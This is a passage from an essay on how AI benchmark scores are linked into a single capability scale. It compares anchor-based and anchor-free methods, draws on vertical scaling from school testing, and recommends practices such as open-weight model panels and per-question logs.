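| Draw 20 plausible abilities for each model (the registered plan) | 40% | 29% |

Under the registered plan, the difference between the two sets of anchors could be due to chance, but in the other two rows it is too large for that. The two scales also disagree on whether the extra price that buyers pay for a more able model rose or fell over the period. With all ten anchors, and with errors ignored, it fell by about half, but it rose when the six flagged anchors were left out.

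The average ability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all the anchors and 1.55 without the flagged six. So the suspect anchors hardly affect the broad rise, but they greatly affect the spacing of models along it. Zhu identified the suspects in his own audit, so the refit measures how much the scale relies on those benchmarks but can't confirm that they are faulty.

He expected saturation to make the estimates worst for the best models, but the typical standard error fell from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest. This happened because companies and leaderboards test strong models on more benchmarks. But his formula assumes the same noise in logits at every level, so it gives a score of 98% as much weight as a score of 50%. A model's standard error therefore can't show how much information a saturated test has lost.

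### Links without anchors

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use no anchors. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For six rounds, they alternate between fitting an S-curve to each benchmark and estimating the models' abilities from the curves. After each round, they rescale the abilities to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

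The three scales therefore get their units from different places, and different events can change them.

| Scale | What sets the unit | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | New results for either model |
| Zhu | The slope of GPQA Diamond | Drift or leaks in that benchmark |
| Lin and Lin | The spread of abilities among all the models | Adding very weak or very strong models |

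If a batch of weak models raised the standard deviation by a quarter, every gap on Lin and Lin's scale would shrink by a fifth, although no model had changed.

Lin and Lin tested whether it is better to keep all eligible benchmarks or a curated set of ten. They withheld whole families of related benchmarks and predicted how models would rank on them. Using all the remaining benchmarks instead of the curated set raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839, or from 0.765 to 0.802 in a larger sample. An old benchmark that no longer separates the best models may still separate weaker ones, which score near the minimum on harder tests.

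Differences in test conditions affected the correlation about as much as adding more benchmarks did. On 66 test benchmarks, the curated set reached a correlation of 0.743, and adding the rest of the pool raised it to 0.794. When benchmarks with unresolved differences in their settings were removed instead, the curated set's correlation rose to 0.791.

Lin and Lin also give less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, which addresses the double counting that Ho and colleagues noticed. When Lin and Lin added four copies of one benchmark, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. The weighting did not noticeably improve predictions. When only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, it also made rankings less stable, until Lin and Lin calculated the weights separately for each model.

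All these tests compare rankings, so they support linking many benchmarks but can't tell us whether the resulting trend has the right shape.

### How schools join tests for successive grades

School testers call this problem vertical scaling. *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2010), a training text from the National Council on Measurement in Education, says a vertical scale should let people judge whether a pupil grew more from third to fourth grade than from seventh to eighth. A claim that AI progress doubled after April 2024 also compares growth in two periods.

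In the 1920s, testers commonly used the spread of ability within a school grade as their unit of measurement. This treated the spread as equal in every grade, which is like assuming that every benchmark covers an equally wide range. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone rejected the assumption in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* (1927), where he calculated that the spread was more than twice as large for high-school seniors as for second-grade children.

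Later scales showed different patterns of growth. *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) compares two of them. A grade-equivalent scale gives each pupil the grade whose typical pupil performs at the same level, so the median pupil gains one unit a year by definition. On these scales the gaps between pupils usually widen with age. Scales based on item response theory (IRT) usually show slowing growth, with gaps that stay the same or shrink. Schulz and Nicewander cite Yen (1986) among the studies that found this, though they suspect that estimation problems caused some of the sharpest shrinkage.

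To show that the scale alone could produce the disagreement, they invented a population of pupils. Average ability rose by about one unit in the first year of school and by less than half a unit in the last, and the spread of abilities was the same in every grade. When they converted the same abilities into grade equivalents, growth became steady, and the spread rose from 0.68 grades in grade 1 to 2.0 in grade 12. A researcher using the first scale would report that learning slows down and weak pupils keep pace with strong ones, while a researcher using the second would report that learning is steady and weak pupils fall further behind.

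A stacked trend in which every benchmark counts for the same height works like the grade-equivalent scale.

Item response theory comes in several versions, so analysts who choose it must still decide how to link the tests. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The sensitivity of value-added modeling to the creation of a vertical scale*, built eight scales from the same answers, which pupils across Colorado gave from 2003 to 2006. They varied the statistical model, how they calibrated the tests and how they estimated each pupil's proficiency. Analysts of AI benchmarks face similar choices. They can give all questions the same slope or let slopes differ, fit all the benchmarks together or the anchors first, and use a single best estimate of ability or a range.

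The choice of linking questions affects the estimate of growth. Testers often link the score scales of two grades by giving pupils in both some of the same questions. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, found that shared questions pitched at the higher grade tend to imply the most growth, but also raise the most doubt about whether scores mean the same thing in both grades. In AI, the counterpart would be running older models on a new benchmark. If the same pattern held, this would show faster progress than running new models on an old benchmark.

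### Where pupils and models differ

The comparison with schools makes AI benchmarks look better linked than they are. A statewide test has thousands of pupils in every grade, while Costa found six or seven models on each bridge, all from a few companies that use similar methods. Neighbouring grades study related material, but a school mathematics test and a set of software faults may have much less in common. Education authorities decide which pupils sit which test, whereas companies choose which benchmark results to publish. Leaked answers can also enter the training data of a whole generation of models.

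But AI researchers can often repair weak links between benchmarks years later by running old models again. A researcher who has kept a copy of a 2019 model can run it on a benchmark written this year, whereas school testers can't give a new test to third-graders from 2019 as they were then.

### What a well-linked series needs

The easiest improvement is to run old models on new tests and new models on old ones. Costa recommends a panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so that researchers can test the same models each time a benchmark changes. Companies may later withdraw models that they offer only through their own services. The panel should also include new but weaker models. These are recent enough for the new tests but still make mistakes on the old ones, so researchers can use them to check whether an old benchmark still works as it used to.

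The choice of bridge models can matter more than their number. The standard error of a slope is proportional to the noise in the scores and inversely proportional to their spread. If the models on the METR bridge had been twice as spread out in ability, about ten would have been enough to detect a 10% change in slope, instead of 31. But the scores must not be too close to a test's floor or ceiling, where the random error in a model's logit is larger. On a test of 500 questions, that error is 0.09 at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%.

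This also limits how far apart in difficulty two tests can be. Suppose that both have a slope of 1 and that we want bridge models to score between 10% and 90% on each. If the new test is 2 units harder, models within a 2.4-unit range of ability qualify. If it is 4.4 units harder, no models qualify, and researchers need a test of intermediate difficulty to connect the two.

Researchers also need results on individual questions so that they can link two versions of a test through shared questions and remove a leaked question without discarding the whole benchmark. Zhu found readable logs of individual answers for only five of his 64 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between his scale and a separate fit to those answers was 0.73, but the correlation was only 0.10 for one benchmark, a set of chess puzzles.

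Charts should mark any change of version or data source, and both versions should be scored on the same models. Zhu's study, for example, first reported that prices had fallen by about 52% a year up to August 2026. Prices up to July came from archived web pages, but August prices came from live pages, which listed different models and sellers. The index dropped in August, but the median price change for the 203 models with prices in both months was zero. In the November revision, Zhu ended the series in July, and the estimated decline fell to 40% a year.

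Finally, analysts should show the trend under several response curves, as Costa's table for MMLU and MMLU-Pro does for a single link. If a change of pace appears with logits, probits and a clipped straight line, it probably doesn't come from the choice of curve. If it appears with only one of them, analysts should say which. They should also show results for different choices of anchors. Zhu publishes all six of his estimates and says that his data can't show which is best.

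### Measures with natural units

Some critics of benchmark charts prefer to measure quantities that already have a unit, such as the length of a task in human working time, the money an AI agent earns, or the time people save by using AI. They doubt that averaging many benchmarks cancels the distortions from each designer's choice of tasks, because designers share habits. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence. These critics would use ordinary benchmarks for rough rankings and for milestones, such as the date when a model first completes a certain kind of task.

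Schulz and Nicewander converted the heights of 160 boys into age equivalents, the height version of grade equivalents. The boys grew by an average of 7.4 centimetres between the ages of 13 and 14, but by only 1.0 centimetre between 17 and 18. On the age-equivalent scale, the median boy gained one year in both periods, so growth looked steady even though it had slowed.

But researchers who use a natural unit still have to choose the tasks, as METR's change of suites showed. Prices have a similar problem. The price per token is measured in dollars, but tokens from a weak model and a strong one are different products. Zhu needed an ability scale to compare them, and as a result his estimates of the yearly fall in price ranged from 29% to 59%.

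Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would be closer to what buyers care about. He had only one measurement of each model's token use per task, from July or August 2026, and had to assume it applied to every earlier month. All twelve of his estimated rates and comparisons were compatible with no change. He withdrew the per-task result from his first version and concluded that a proper series would need new token counts every month.

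Such measures also tend to be narrower than what people want to know. The maximum length of text a model can read at once has a clear unit, but few people would accept it as a measure of general capability. Profits and time saved cover more of what matters, but they become available later than benchmark scores, cost more to collect, and depend on the people and firms using the model as well as the model.
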